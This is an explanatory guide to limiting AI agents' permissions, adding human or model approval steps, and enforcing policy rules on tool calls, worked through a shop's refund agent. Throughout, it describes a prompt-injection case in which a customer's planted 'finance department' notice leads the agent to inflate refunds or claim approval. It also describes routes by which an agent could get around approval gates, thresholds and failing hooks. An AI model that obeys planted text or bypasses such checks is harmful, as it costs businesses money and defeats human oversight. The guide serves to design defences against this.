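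In early December 2026, AWS previewed identities for individual agents in IAM. According to *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), the feature uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs. AWS compares a program's running environment with a template and issues short-lived credentials if they match. One kind lasts at most an hour. The other, a certificate, lasts 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten it to one hour. Short lifetimes give a thief less time to use a stolen credential, but a thief could still issue many refunds within an hour.

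AWS says it aims to give each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". A separate identity doesn't achieve this by itself. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that an agent with a broad role keeps all of that role's access, whatever its identity is called. As of December 2, it was unclear how the new identities would relate to customers' existing roles.

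A separate identity makes it easier to tell who did what. When an agent runs on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's credentials, AWS records its actions under the engineer's name. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how to mark the engineer's token so that the records distinguish the person from the agent, though the agent's permissions stay the same.

### Google Cloud roles

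Google Cloud also has a service called Identity and Access Management, where administrators grant roles to people or to service accounts (accounts for programs). If two agents share a service account, each has all the permissions the other needs. In late 2025, Google began previewing identities for individual agents, which let an administrator grant a role to one agent without granting it to the rest.

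The agent's role matters as much as its account. Google's basic Editor role allows changes to most of the resources in a project, which is far too much access for an agent that only needs to update one database. An administrator can instead create a custom role with only the necessary permissions. These roles control access to resources in Google Cloud, so if the shop's payments run through another company's system, the refund cap depends on the account the agent uses there. The same is true of agents on the other four platforms.

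### Limits on the list of tools

An agent's account may have permissions that the agent has no tool to use. Suppose the shop's agent account can export the whole customer database because the payment system doesn't offer a narrower role. If the agent only has tools to look up an order, refund it and email the customer, it can't run the export.

In Agentforce, builders assign actions to topics, each covering one kind of job, such as order management. Salesforce recommends giving a topic only the actions its job requires. An agent cannot use an action that nobody has assigned to a topic.

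In AWS's harness, a setting called allowedTools lists the tools an agent can use. Without it, an agent gets the managed defaults, which since November 2026 have included a tool for delegating work to other agents.

A short list of tools can still give an agent broad access, because a single tool that sends arbitrary web requests or runs code may be able to use everything the agent's account can reach. A tool that can edit any record is nearly as bad. For custom actions that partners distribute in packages, Salesforce prohibits inputs that let the user freely choose a record ID, object name or field name. The shop could likewise replace a general "update order" tool with one that can only change the delivery date.

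Administrators should also check which account each tool uses, since it may not be the agent's. AWS's connector to its software marketplace, for example, signs in with the role of the gateway that the agent's requests pass through. Its three tools only read data, so this is harmless, but a company that used a gateway's role to issue refunds would have to restrict that role too.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

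Microsoft notes that an autonomous system can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. It attributes this to unclear boundaries, overly broad permissions and loosely governed tools, but the same thing can happen when permissions are as narrow as the job allows.

Suppose the shop gives its agent a dedicated account with a $500 cap, three tools and a check on the customer's identity. A customer asks for $80 back for broken headphones that the shop replaced last week. The account may issue refunds, the amount is under the cap and the order belongs to the customer, so the refund goes through. The agent might also misread a ticket and refund the wrong order when a customer has two. Lowering the cap to $50 would stop both mistakes, but also every legitimate refund above $50.

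An IT agent that grants access needs an account with permission to add people to groups. An administrator can exclude the payroll group, but the agent must be able to add people to the others to be useful. For those groups, the permission allows the agent to add a contractor whether the contractor needs access for a project or only claims to.

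## How does an agent stop and wait for a person's approval?

An approval step holds an agent's tool call while a person checks something that a permission setting cannot check. For example, when an IT agent proposes to add a contractor to a project folder, a supervisor can phone the project's manager and ask whether the contractor works on the project.

Agent platforms pause for approval in two ways. With inline confirmation, the agent asks the user in their current conversation. With asynchronous approval, the software sends the question to someone else, saves its progress and resumes when the answer arrives, which may be the next day. Inline confirmation takes seconds, but it only helps if the user would notice a mistake and want to stop it. Asynchronous approval is slower, but it lets an online shop, for example, ask a supervisor to approve a refund instead of asking the customer who requested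 it.

### Confirmation in the conversation

In Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic, which closed to new customers in July 2026, a developer can require user confirmation for individual actions. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, when the model picks such an action, the service returns control to the company's application and sends it the proposed call, with its inputs and a unique ID. The application lets the user confirm or deny the action and includes the answer in its next request to the agent. The action runs only if the user confirms it. While the application has control, it can also run the developer's own checks, such as comparing a refund with the price of the order.

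AWS recommends this feature as a safeguard against prompt injection, and it works well when the user is the victim. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize a supplier's invoice, and planted text in the invoice tells the agent to send a payment. The employee sees a request to confirm a payment they never asked for and denies it. On the shop's website, however, the customer who wrote the fake notice from the finance department is also the person who answers the confirmation question, so they will approve an $800 refund. Inline confirmation can still protect honest customers from the agent's mistakes, such as canceling the wrong order.

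Salesforce and Google also offered inline confirmation in 2025. Salesforce's Agentforce let builders require the user's confirmation for individual actions. Google's Agent Development Kit, a code library for building agents, let developers require confirmation for every call to a tool or only for some calls, such as those above a certain amount.

Microsoft has planned a similar switch for Copilot Studio. According to a roadmap entry published on September 1, 2026, a maker can turn it on for a particular tool in a particular agent. Each call to that tool then pauses, and a request describing what the agent intends to do appears in the channel where people use the agent, such as Teams. The person can approve the call, approve it for the session, or deny it. The entry listed the switch as "in development", with general availability due that month. Microsoft has postponed other Copilot Studio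 controls, so an administrator should check that the switch exists in their environment before relying on it.

The option to approve for a whole session needs particular care. An employee working through a queue of tickets might choose it on an $80 refund to avoid further questions. The option's name suggests that the agent could then issue the $800 refund on the next ticket without asking. Makers also control the switch, so an administrator who wants a person to check every large refund depends on each maker to turn it on.

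### A $750 refund from request to payment

Suppose a customer's $750 television arrives with a cracked screen. The shop lets its agent refund up to $500 and wants a supervisor to decide on anything larger. Its refund tool is an agent flow, a fixed sequence of steps in Copilot Studio that an agent can call.

1. The agent calls the flow with the order number and the amount. A condition in the flow finds that 750 is more than 500.
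2. The flow sends a request to a supervisor and pauses. The platform stores the order number, the amount and the flow's place in the sequence.
3. The supervisor reads the request, looks at the customer's photo of the screen and approves the refund.
4. The flow resumes with the stored values and tells the payment system to refund $750.
5. The flow returns the result to the agent, which tells the customer.

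An approval step is a gate only if the agent's run pauses until a person decides. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) describes three teams that say their workflow requires human approval. One team has a card in Microsoft Teams that no workflow is waiting for, and another has a yes/no field that the calling program fills in. Only the third has a run that stops before the tool call and resumes when an identified person decides. An employee looking at the card might not be able to tell that no workflow is waiting and that the action, such as a refund, may already have gone through.

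Agents in Copilot Studio normally have to get an answer from a flow within two minutes, which is too short if the supervisor is away. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists asynchronous responses among the changes for May 2026. These let a flow run longer and return its result to the agent when it finishes.

If the supervisor never answers, the shop's flow won't pay the refund, but the request stays open and the customer still has a broken television. The shop needs a deadline. For example, it could pass the request to a second supervisor after four hours and reject it after a day with a message that a member of staff will call. A tutorial by ATA Learning shows how to build a similar flow, in which fixed rules handle small refunds, a person decides the rest, and the request escalates if nobody answers.

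An agent can also treat silence as a refusal. *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (El Bruno, 2026) presents a sample program that does this using Microsoft Agent Framework, a developer toolkit separate from Copilot Studio. The program gives the user five seconds to answer and up to five attempts, then denies the action. A shop would give its supervisors far more time, but it would benefit from the sample's rule that a denial lasts for the rest of the user's prompt, so the model can't keep asking until a tired person says yes.

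A refund can still go wrong after the supervisor approves it. If the payment system is down and the flow stops trying, the supervisor will wrongly believe that the customer has the money. If a payment goes through without a confirmation and the flow tries again, the customer may be paid twice and receive $1,500. Developers usually prevent this by giving each refund a unique ID, so that the payment system can recognize and ignore a duplicate. The facts may also have changed during the pause, for instance because a colleague refunded the same customer by phone, so the flow should look up the order again just before it pays.

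### Approval inside a flow and approval as a tool

Microsoft provides a ready-made action for this kind of pause, called a multistage approval. According to Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*, a maker adds it to an agent flow and sets up one or more stages. A manual stage goes to named people, and the maker chooses whether the first response decides or everyone must approve. By default, an approval moves the request to the next stage and a rejection ends it. The maker can place conditions between stages, so the shop could send refunds above $2,000 to its finance department after the supervisor has approved them. The flow fails if the same person appears in both stages, so large refunds would fail in a small shop where one person runs both support and finance.

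A request for information is more flexible than a yes/no decision. Microsoft describes a flow that pauses, emails a form to the reviewers and uses their answers in later steps. The answers can be text, numbers, dates or choices from a list. A supervisor who has agreed on a partial refund with the customer could enter 600, and the flow would refund $600 instead of $750. If several reviewers receive the form, the flow uses the first response.

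It isn't clear that either action is ready for real refunds. Microsoft's *Human in the loop*, the reference page for their connector, marks both as previews, and Microsoft says its preview features aren't meant for production use. In October 2025, Microsoft moved the general release of multistage approvals (formerly "advanced approvals") to March 2026. A company that doesn't want to depend on a preview could use the older, simpler approvals in Power Automate.

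Where the request sits in the process matters more than its type. Microsoft (2025) also describes adding the request for information to an agent as a tool, but an agent runs a tool only when it judges the tool relevant, as Gomez (2026) points out in *Copilot Studio*. An agent that has a refund tool and a separate tool for asking a supervisor may issue the refund without asking. The planted notice could even include a claim that a supervisor has already agreed, which would give the agent a reason not to ask. If the request is inside the refund flow, before the payment step, the agent can't skip it.

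This position also ties the approval to the exact refund. The maker maps the flow's values, such as the order number and the amount, to fields in the approval request, and the payment step can use the same values. No model runs between the supervisor's decision and the payment. In a weaker design, the flow only returns the word "approved" to the agent, which then calls a separate refund tool. The model has to fill in the amount again, and it might enter the wrong one, such as 7,500, or follow a new message from the customer.

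AWS's user confirmation also ties the user's answer to a proposed call and its inputs, but the company's own application controls how the inputs appear. If it shows only "Issue the refund?", the user can't notice a wrong amount. In its roadmap entry for the per-tool switch, Microsoft promises a description of the intended action but doesn't specify whether it will include every input. A maker can check this by changing the refund amount in a test and seeing whether the approval request changes too.

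### Supervised tools in ServiceNow

ServiceNow lets builders set a tool to wait for a person or to run on its own. Its *Building AI Agents Guide* calls these modes "copilot" and "autopilot". The shop could put its order lookup on autopilot and its refunds on copilot. Workflows have their own mode, which is copilot by default. The guide gives no default for an individual agent's tools, so the builder should set the mode on each one.

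This setting is easy to confuse with a written instruction. The guide's sample agent has an instruction ending "NEVER modify without user approval". Relying on that instruction is harmless in the sample, because the agent's two tools only look up incidents and search the web. But if a builder copies the sample and adds a tool that updates records in autopilot mode, the instruction becomes the only safeguard against unapproved changes, and a planted notice might override it.

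An administrator can also remove the supervision with a system property that lets workflows run fully autonomously, overriding the settings of any tools in them that aren't automated. ServiceNow gives the default as false, so tools keep their own settings unless someone changes the property. If an administrator sets it to true, a workflow could issue refunds without asking for approval, even if the refund tool is in copilot mode. Confirming that a tool is supervised therefore requires checking this property as well as the tool's own settings.

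### Who may approve

Inline confirmation gives the decision to whoever is using the agent, even if they lack the authority to make it. If the agent uses its own account, the junior employee with the $100 cap can confirm a $400 refund. The shop could prevent this by routing such requests to a supervisor or by having the agent act with the employee's permissions.

In a multistage approval, the maker names the approvers by email address or Entra account. The request always shows the flow's creator, which Microsoft says prevents people from faking the sender. So supervisors see the maker's name on every refund request, whoever started the agent. The maker should include in the details which employee or customer is behind the request, since a supervisor may want to treat a customer's fifth refund in a month differently from the first.

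Copilot Studio also has agents that operate websites and desktop programs as a person would, and these have their own form of review. According to Microsoft, these agents send review requests to designated human supervisors. If the tool uses end-user credentials, the requests go to the person who set up the connection, but only if that person is also a designated supervisor.

Developers who build an approval step themselves also have to check the approver's identity. Bertram explains this for Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents in code. Foundry can pause an agent indefinitely, but it has no approver role and no built-in record of approvals. The developer has to write code that ties each decision to a named person and saves what that person saw. If the application accepts a shared key in place of a personal sign-in, anyone who finds the key can approve a refund. The service may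 keep accepting old keys for minutes or sometimes hours after they are turned off.

### Other routes to the same tool

A gate in the refund flow covers only refunds that go through the flow. If the agent also has the payment connector as an ordinary tool, it can issue the $750 refund there without anyone's approval. A second agent, built by another maker, can do the same. Microsoft's planned switch works per tool and per agent, so turning it on for the first agent would not gate the second. An agent that can use a computer might also open the payment system's website and fill in the refund form.

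Settings on an agent don't necessarily protect the system behind it, as Gomez found with a demonstration for a conference. Three Copilot Studio agents shared one MCP server with eight tools, and each agent could use only its own subset. The sales agent, for example, couldn't retrieve a customer's credit profile. The server had no authentication, although Gomez had expected it to enforce the same limits. It couldn't tell the sales agent from the finance agent, or either from another program. An approval switch on an agent would have the same weakness if another program could call the refund server directly.

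The shop can block most of these routes with the accounts from the previous section. It could create an account that can refund up to $2,000, use it only inside the approval flow, and limit every agent's own account to refunds of $500. If an agent bypassed the flow, the payment system would then refuse its $750 refund. The shop would also have to protect the flow, because a maker who can edit it could delete the approval stage.

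Another option is to check every tool call. Hooks, a preview feature from September 2026, can do this for Copilot Studio agents that run on the Microsoft Copilot harness (formerly the GitHub Copilot harness; Microsoft, 2026). But Gomez reports that the agent continues if the hook's workflow fails or times out. Hooks are therefore poorly suited to waiting for a supervisor's approval, because the refund could go through if the supervisor answers too slowly.

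### When a model does the approving

Supervisors may take hours to answer. To avoid the wait, a maker can use Microsoft's AI approvals, in which a language model replaces the approver in one stage of a multistage approval. The maker writes the criteria in ordinary language and supplies documents, images or other information. The model then approves or rejects the request and gives its reasons.

In its announcement, Microsoft promises that decisions that used to take days can happen in seconds. It also predicts fewer errors because "AI follows your rules exactly", but gives no error rates for either models or people. Microsoft is much more cautious in its FAQ, where it warns that AI approvals can misread ambiguous inputs and poor scans, can't ask clarifying questions, and might miss an expense that a person would find suspiciously high for the trip. A company deciding whether to use the feature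 for refunds should plan for these limitations.

The amount of human oversight depends on the path a request takes. In Microsoft's main example, an AI stage first screens an expense claim. If the model approves the claim and the amount is no more than $5,000, the process ends there. Larger claims go on to a manager, a second AI stage and finally the finance department. A $4,900 claim can therefore be approved without any person seeing it, although people wrote the criteria, chose the threshold and can read the model's reasons afterwards.

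A model may also fail to reach a decision. Microsoft gives the example of a maker who tells the model to approve expenses under $500 and reject those over $300. A $400 expense fits both instructions, so the stage returns "Analysis failed". By default, a request without a decision continues to the next stage. This is safe if a person reviews it there. But in the expense process above, the next stage checks the amount, and $400 is well below the $5,000 threshold. Going by Microsoft's description, the claim could end as approved although neither a model nor a person had approved it. A maker should test this case and route undecided requests to a person.

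Prompt injection is a further problem, because the approving model may read the same text as the agent. If the shop gives it the customer's ticket, it also reads the fake notice from the finance department. It has some advantages over the agent, since its job is narrower and the maker can supply the order record alongside the ticket, but a notice that fools one language model may well fool another. The $500 limit doesn't need a model, because an ordinary condition can compare two numbers without misreading them. The model is more useful for questions that fixed rules can't answer, such as whether the photo shows a cracked screen.

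Microsoft recommends that highly sensitive approvals, including financial transactions and personnel decisions, go through a human stage. For the $750 television, the model could check the photo and prepare a recommendation, and the supervisor could make the decision. This would save less time than a fully automatic approval, but a person would see the ticket before any money was paid.

A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio announced the feature's general availability for October 28, 2025, but an update postponed it without a new date. Makers who try the preview need enough Copilot Credits, Microsoft's unit of billing, because an approval with an AI stage stalls when the credits run out, though for refunds a stalled request is better than an automatic payment.

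### Approval fatigue

AWS's objection to human review is that people stop paying attention if they have to approve too much. Suppose one in 500 refund requests at the shop is fraudulent. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.8% of the time and will clear the queue faster than a careful colleague. After a few hundred legitimate requests, clicking "Approve" may become a habit.

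One option is to ask for approval less often. An $80 refund doesn't need a supervisor's approval if the shop can afford an occasional mistake of that size. If the shop issues 200 refunds a day and a supervisor needs three minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes ten hours a day. If only ten are above $500, reviewing just those takes half an hour, and the supervisor has time to read each ticket properly.

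However, a threshold lets the fraudulent $480 refund through, and an agent could get around it by refunding the $750 television in two payments of $375. The shop can prevent split payments from evading the limit by applying it to the total refunded on an order. It could also send a random sample of the smaller refunds to the supervisor, which would catch some fraudulent ones like the $480 refund with little extra work.

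A supervisor can also decide faster if the request shows the price of the order, the proposed refund, any earlier refunds and the customer's photo. The flow should take these figures directly from the order system. If the agent writes the summary, it may repeat a planted notice that has fooled it, stating in its own neutral wording that "Finance has approved a higher limit for this order". The request should also link to the original ticket, where the supervisor can see that the notice came from the customer.

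Approving a whole session at once and letting a model approve also reduce the number of questions. But unlike a better summary, both remove a person's check on individual refunds, including the large ones that led the shop to add the gate.

The shop can test how attentive its supervisors are by occasionally mixing in made-up requests that a careful reader would reject, with the payment step disabled. This is more useful than looking at the approval rate, which should be high anyway because most requests deserve approval. If supervisors approve six of twenty made-up requests, adding more approval steps is unlikely to help until each supervisor has fewer requests to read.

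## How can fixed rules decide on each tool call?

A policy engine outside the model can check every refund against a $500 limit. The check doesn't require a supervisor, who might start approving requests out of habit. AWS sells such an engine as Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (AgentCore Policy). It became generally available in thirteen AWS regions on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

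### The gateway between the agent and its tools

An agent that uses AgentCore Policy sends its tool calls to a gateway instead of straight to the tools. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes the gateway as a single access point to MCP servers, ordinary programming interfaces and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand), all of which the agent can use as MCP tools. A company stores its rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to one or more gateways, which then check every call against the rules before passing it on. Because the rules are separate from the agent's code, a security team can tighten a limit without asking the agent's developers to change it.

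Suppose the online shop runs its refund agent on AWS, and the agent tries to refund $80 for the broken headphones. The gateway receives the tool call together with a token from the shop's sign-in system. The token contains claims, which are statements about whoever is making the request, such as a username or a role. The gateway combines the call and the token into an authorization request:

| Part of the request | In the shop's case | Where it comes from |
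|---|---|---|
| Principal (who is asking) | The refund agent's account | The token |
| Tags (facts about the principal) | Username and role | The token |
| Action | Issue a refund | The tool call |
| Resource | The shop's gateway | The gateway |
| Inputs | Order number, $80 | The tool call |
| Current time | The date and time in UTC | AWS |

### Claims from the token and inputs from the model

The sign-in system issues the claims, and the model can't alter them. But the model writes the tool call's inputs. So the fake notice from the finance department might get the model to change the amount from 80 to 800, but it can't give the agent's account a manager's role.

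A rule can combine information from the token with information from the model. In one example from AWS, a retailer's agent may apply a bulk discount only for customers with Platinum status who order at least 50 items, and never on limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's status comes from the token, while the quantity and product types come from the model. The policy engine denies the discount if the model enters a quantity of 30. But if the customer ordered 30 items and the model mistakenly enters 60, the engine allows the discount, because it can't check whether the quantity is correct.

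A rule can make an input more trustworthy by comparing it with a claim in the token. For example, the shop could permit an order lookup only if the customer number in the call matches the one in the token, so the agent couldn't look up one customer's orders during another customer's session. This requires a separate token for each customer. If the website agent uses one account for everyone, the token contains no customer number to compare.

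### The parts of a Cedar rule

Administrators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule has an effect, a scope and a condition. The shop's refund rule could look like this, with the gateway's long identifier shortened:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
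  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The effect is "permit"; the alternative is "forbid". The scope, in parentheses, specifies the caller, the tool and the gateway. This rule accepts any account with a valid token, but the shop could restrict it to the refund agent's username. The condition follows "when" and can refer to the tool's inputs and the token's claims. A rule can also have an "unless" clause for exceptions.

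The policy engine denies a call if any forbid rule matches it. Otherwise, the engine allows the call if at least one permit rule matches and denies it if none does. Because of this default deny, an agent can't use a newly added tool until a permit rule covers it. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

An exception to a forbid rule doesn't grant permission. If the shop forbids refunds "unless the user is a supervisor", supervisors still can't issue refunds until a separate rule permits it.

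A forbid rule overrides any permit rule, so it is useful in an emergency. AWS's sample code includes a rule that forbids all refunds. If the shop found planted notices in dozens of tickets, it could add such a rule to stop refunds through the gateway, then remove it later, without changing the rules that normally permit refunds.

### Testing the refund rules

The shop also refuses refunds on orders more than 90 days old. AWS gives an example of such a rule, which forbids a refund if the order date plus 90 days is earlier than the current time. The two rules together give these results:

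| Refund | Age of the order | Permit rule (below $500) | Forbid rule (over 90 days) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 10 days | Matches | Doesn't match | Allowed |
| $500 | 10 days | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Denied |
| $750 | 10 days | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Denied |
| $120 | 120 days | Matches | Matches | Denied |

The shop wanted to let its agent refund up to $500, so denying a refund of exactly $500 is a mistake. AWS makes the same mistake in its documentation, where it states the requirement as "$500 or less" but writes a rule that permits only amounts below 500. Changing `<` to `<=` fixes the rule.

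Here the mistake makes the rule too strict, which still causes problems. If the shop's approval flow accepts only refunds above $500, neither the agent nor a supervisor can issue a refund of exactly $500. After the denial, the agent might also retry with $499, which would go through and leave the customer a dollar short. The rule is valid Cedar and easy to misread as correct, so the shop should test amounts just below, at and just above each limit.

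The limit must also use the same unit as the refund tool. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, the usual way for programs to store fractions, but its decimal type can hold dollar amounts with up to four decimal places. If the shop's refund tool takes whole cents instead, a $500 limit has to be written as 50,000. With a limit of 500, the agent couldn't even refund a $5 phone case.

The 90-day rule relies on a feature that AWS added after the first version of AgentCore Policy. AWS still lists date comparisons as unsupported, but its page on time-based rules, *時間型政策支援*, shows how to use them and includes a rule that permits refunds only in January 2025. The times are in UTC, so for a shop in California the refund period ends at 4 p.m. on January 31.

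The 90-day rule has a more serious weakness. AWS supplies the current time, but in its example the order date is a tool input, which the model writes. If a customer falsely claims in a ticket that the order is from last week, the model might enter that date, and the forbid rule wouldn't match. If the date is optional, the model might leave it out, and a rule that forbids only old dates wouldn't match then either. The rule still helps when the agent copies the correct date from the order record but overlooks the time limit. To enforce the limit reliably, the refund tool should look up the date itself.

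### Ten refunds of $400

Suppose the agent issues ten refunds of $400 in one afternoon. Each is below $500, so the policy engine allows all ten, and $4,000 leaves the shop's account.

Standard Cedar rules are stateless, so each decision depends only on the current request. The tenth request for a $400 refund doesn't include the $3,600 that the shop has already paid. If the limit were lowered to $100, it would just take more refunds to lose the same amount. Adding the running total to the tool's inputs wouldn't help either, because the model would supply the total.

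The shop therefore needs a counter outside the rules, most simply in the refund tool or the payment system, which could allow the agent $2,000 a day. Five refunds of $400 would use up this budget, and the tool would reject the sixth. The tool has to check the budget and reserve the money in a single step, or two simultaneous refunds could both draw on the last $400. The tool should also fail closed, paying nothing if it gets no response from the counter.

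The shop also has to decide which refunds to count toward a limit. A limit per order would stop the agent from refunding the same television ten times, but not from issuing ten wrong refunds on ten different orders. A daily limit covers both cases, but it would also block legitimate refunds if a delivery truck full of televisions overturned. Using both limits and sending refunds above the daily one to a supervisor would solve most of these problems.

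The gateway can also consult an outside service. AgentCore lets developers add an interceptor, a function that the gateway runs on each request. Nirmata (2026), the company behind the policy engine Kyverno, describes an interceptor that passes details of each call to Kyverno for a decision. The shop could use an interceptor to consult its refund counter. To deny a call, the interceptor must return only a response. Nirmata warns that if it also returns a request to forward, the gateway may ignore the denial and run the call. Developers should therefore test a denied refund by checking in the payment system that no money has moved.

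*Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (AInauten News, August 2026) reported that AWS has since added temporal policies and rate limiting to AgentCore. Temporal policies can take earlier events in a session into account. For example, one could permit a refund only after the agent has looked up the order. Administrators write these policies in Dogwood, an open-source language that AWS built on Cedar and that also accepts existing Cedar rules.

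Such a rule can use only the history of the current session. If the shop starts a new session for every ticket, the rule treats each ticket's refund as the first. Rate limiting could slow the refunds down, but a limit on the number of calls treats a $20 refund the same as a $400 one. A shop that wants a firm daily limit in dollars should still set it in the payment system.

### Writing rules in plain language

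An administrator who doesn't know Cedar can describe a rule in ordinary English, such as "The refund agent may issue refunds of up to $500", and a language model translates it into Cedar. AWS first checks the draft against a list of the available tools and their inputs. The check fails if, for example, the draft refers to a "total" but the refund tool's input is named "amount". A program called Cedar Analysis then turns the rules into mathematical formulas and looks for logical errors. AWS uses the findings to guide corrections.

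AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists the kinds of errors it looks for: rules that allow too much, rules that allow too little, and conditions that no request can satisfy. In one AWS example, a rule permits refunds only for customers whose status is both Gold and Platinum. No customer has both, so the rule never permits a refund. It should use "or" instead of "and". Another rule permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, which covers every order.

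Rules that look reasonable separately can also conflict. AWS describes a rule that permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another that forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The second blocks everything that the first permits. When an administrator attaches rules to a gateway, AWS checks the whole set for such conflicts. If it finds one, the operation fails with an explanation.

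Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a set of rules. In AWS's example, an administrator edits the rule on bulk discounts so that it excludes limited-edition products only if the order is for more than 200 items. The added condition loosens the rule because it narrows the exception. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and the analysis labels the new version "More permissive". When the shop corrects its $500 limit, the comparison should show that the new version permits more refunds and leaves the permissions for every other tool unchanged. Any other difference would mean that the edit had a side effect.

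None of these checks would have found the original mistake, because a limit of "below $500" is neither contradictory nor too broad. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Frank Dickson, the chief analyst at Dickson Research, says that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is correct. Somebody who knows the shop's refund policy still has to read the rules. Cedar rules are easier to read than ordinary program code because they are short and resemble sentences.

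Developers can also turn off the automated checks. One of AWS's code samples creates a refund rule with the setting "FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS", while another uses "IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS". Judging by its name, the second setting accepts a rule regardless of what the analysis finds. A developer who copies that sample could save a rule that permits every refund, so an administrator should check which setting the company's code uses.

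### Hidden tools and log-only mode

When an agent requests its list of tools, the gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always deny. If no rule permits the tool for exporting the customer database, the model never receives its name or description and is unlikely to try to use it. The refund tool stays on the list because the rules permit some refunds. Hiding a tool is only an extra precaution, since the policy engine would still deny the export if planted text gave the model the tool's name.

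A company can test its rules before enforcing them. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a LOG_ONLY mode, in which the policy engine records whether it would have allowed or denied each call but doesn't enforce the decision, and an ENFORCE mode, in which it does. AWS also lets administrators set a single new rule to log-only and test it while the others remain in force.

A week in log-only mode might show the shop several denials of refunds for exactly $500, which would reveal the mistake in the rule. The shop would need other controls in the meantime, because log-only mode stops the whole engine from blocking anything. If somebody forgets to switch to ENFORCE afterwards, an $800 refund will go through, and the log will show that the engine would have denied it.

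### AWS Greenlight

According to Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026), Greenlight has been in preview since December 1, 2026. It drafts rules for agents, checks them mathematically and, once the customer approves them, sends them to an enforcement point outside the agent. The enforcement point can be AgentCore Gateway or Strands Box, an open-source program that isolates an agent from the rest of a computer system. Customers who use AgentCore Gateway therefore keep the same checkpoint, and Greenlight mainly adds ways to create and test the rules.

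Greenlight's language model can draft rules from a company's procedures, security standards and business data, and from logs of past tool calls. A team can then see which of the logged calls a proposed rule would have blocked. According to Pogorelec, Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations that the team hasn't allowed. Greenlight can later propose rule changes based on what the agent has been doing.

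Drafting rules from past behavior could be convenient for a shop that never wrote down its exceptions. Mzekandaba reports AWS's view that this method catches such unwritten nuances. But it could also turn old mistakes into rules. If the agent has mistakenly granted a $20 goodwill refund on every late delivery for months, the drafted rules might include the refund as the shop's policy, and the person who approves them would have to notice the error.

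In CBINEWS, Dickson names three improvements Greenlight makes over AgentCore Policy. Greenlight checks whether any order in which an agent could call its tools would break a rule. Its rules can depend on what has happened earlier in a task, although AgentCore's temporal policies have offered something similar since August. It also searches for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and emailing any address. Power Platform's connector groups can keep such a pair apart, but an administrator has to identify the pair first.

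Preethi C N, AWS's director of AgentCore, told Millward that Greenlight gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". This can be true of a rule as written, but the rule may still be wrong. If the shop's rule allows only refunds "below $500", Greenlight will refuse a $500 refund every time, even if the shop meant to allow it.

The proofs also depend on assumptions, which Dickson says AWS's documentation states openly. The analysis assumes tools report accurately what they have done, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. Some questions have no conclusive answer. The analysis of an agent's permissions covers only the gateway the customer specifies, so it can't confirm that the agent has no access to another gateway.

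Several practical questions were still open in early December. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director whom CBINEWS also interviewed, asks what happens when an agent tries something that nobody has written a rule for. Default deny covers unapproved tools, but not unexpected uses of an approved tool. For example, the refund tool might take a currency as an input, and 400 British pounds are worth more than $500. AWS also hasn't published export terms, so customers don't know whether they can move their rules to another vendor. Support for multi-agent systems is planned but not yet available.

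There is little evidence from everyday use so far. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow airline policies. The mortgage-audit company LoanLogics wants its agents to follow thousands of lenders' policies and to keep records that explain each decision. Pogorelec reports that Salesforce and ServiceNow are among the companies adding Greenlight to their products or planning to, but administrators can't rely on it on either platform until it is added.

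### Fixed rules on the other platforms

Administrators of Google's gateway can set access rules through Google Cloud's Identity and Access Management. The rules determine which agent may call which tool, and conditions can separate tools that only read data from those that change it. Such rules would keep an internal help-desk agent from calling the refund tool. The read-only conditions rely on labels that each tool's developer supplies, so a mislabeled tool could get past them. A dollar limit is harder to enforce because the gateway would have to check the amount in each call. Unless a test shows that the gateway refuses a $750 refund, the shop should set the limit in the refund tool.

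Salesforce puts fixed logic inside the agent. In October 2025, it announced Agent Script, a language that combines instructions for the model with ordinary program steps. A builder can make an action available only when, for example, the agent has verified the customer's identity. The script can also fill in an action's input from a stored value, such as the verified customer ID. The shop's script could take the refund amount from the order record, so a planted notice couldn't change it. However, these rules belong to one agent and its builder, so if another employee builds a second refund agent, it needs its own copy.

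Salesforce administrators can set a broader limit with a validation rule, an older feature that rejects a record if its values fail a check defined by a formula. If the shop stores each refund as a Salesforce record and pays only after the record is saved, a validation rule can reject any amount above $500. The rule applies to people as well as agents, so the shop would have to exempt its supervisors.

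ServiceNow offers something similar with business rules, which run when a person or program saves a record and can cancel the change. A business rule on the refunds table would cover every agent that writes to it, including agents built later. Developers can write scripts that skip business rules, though, so an administrator should check any scripts an agent uses as tools. A condition in a ServiceNow workflow covers only the actions in that workflow.

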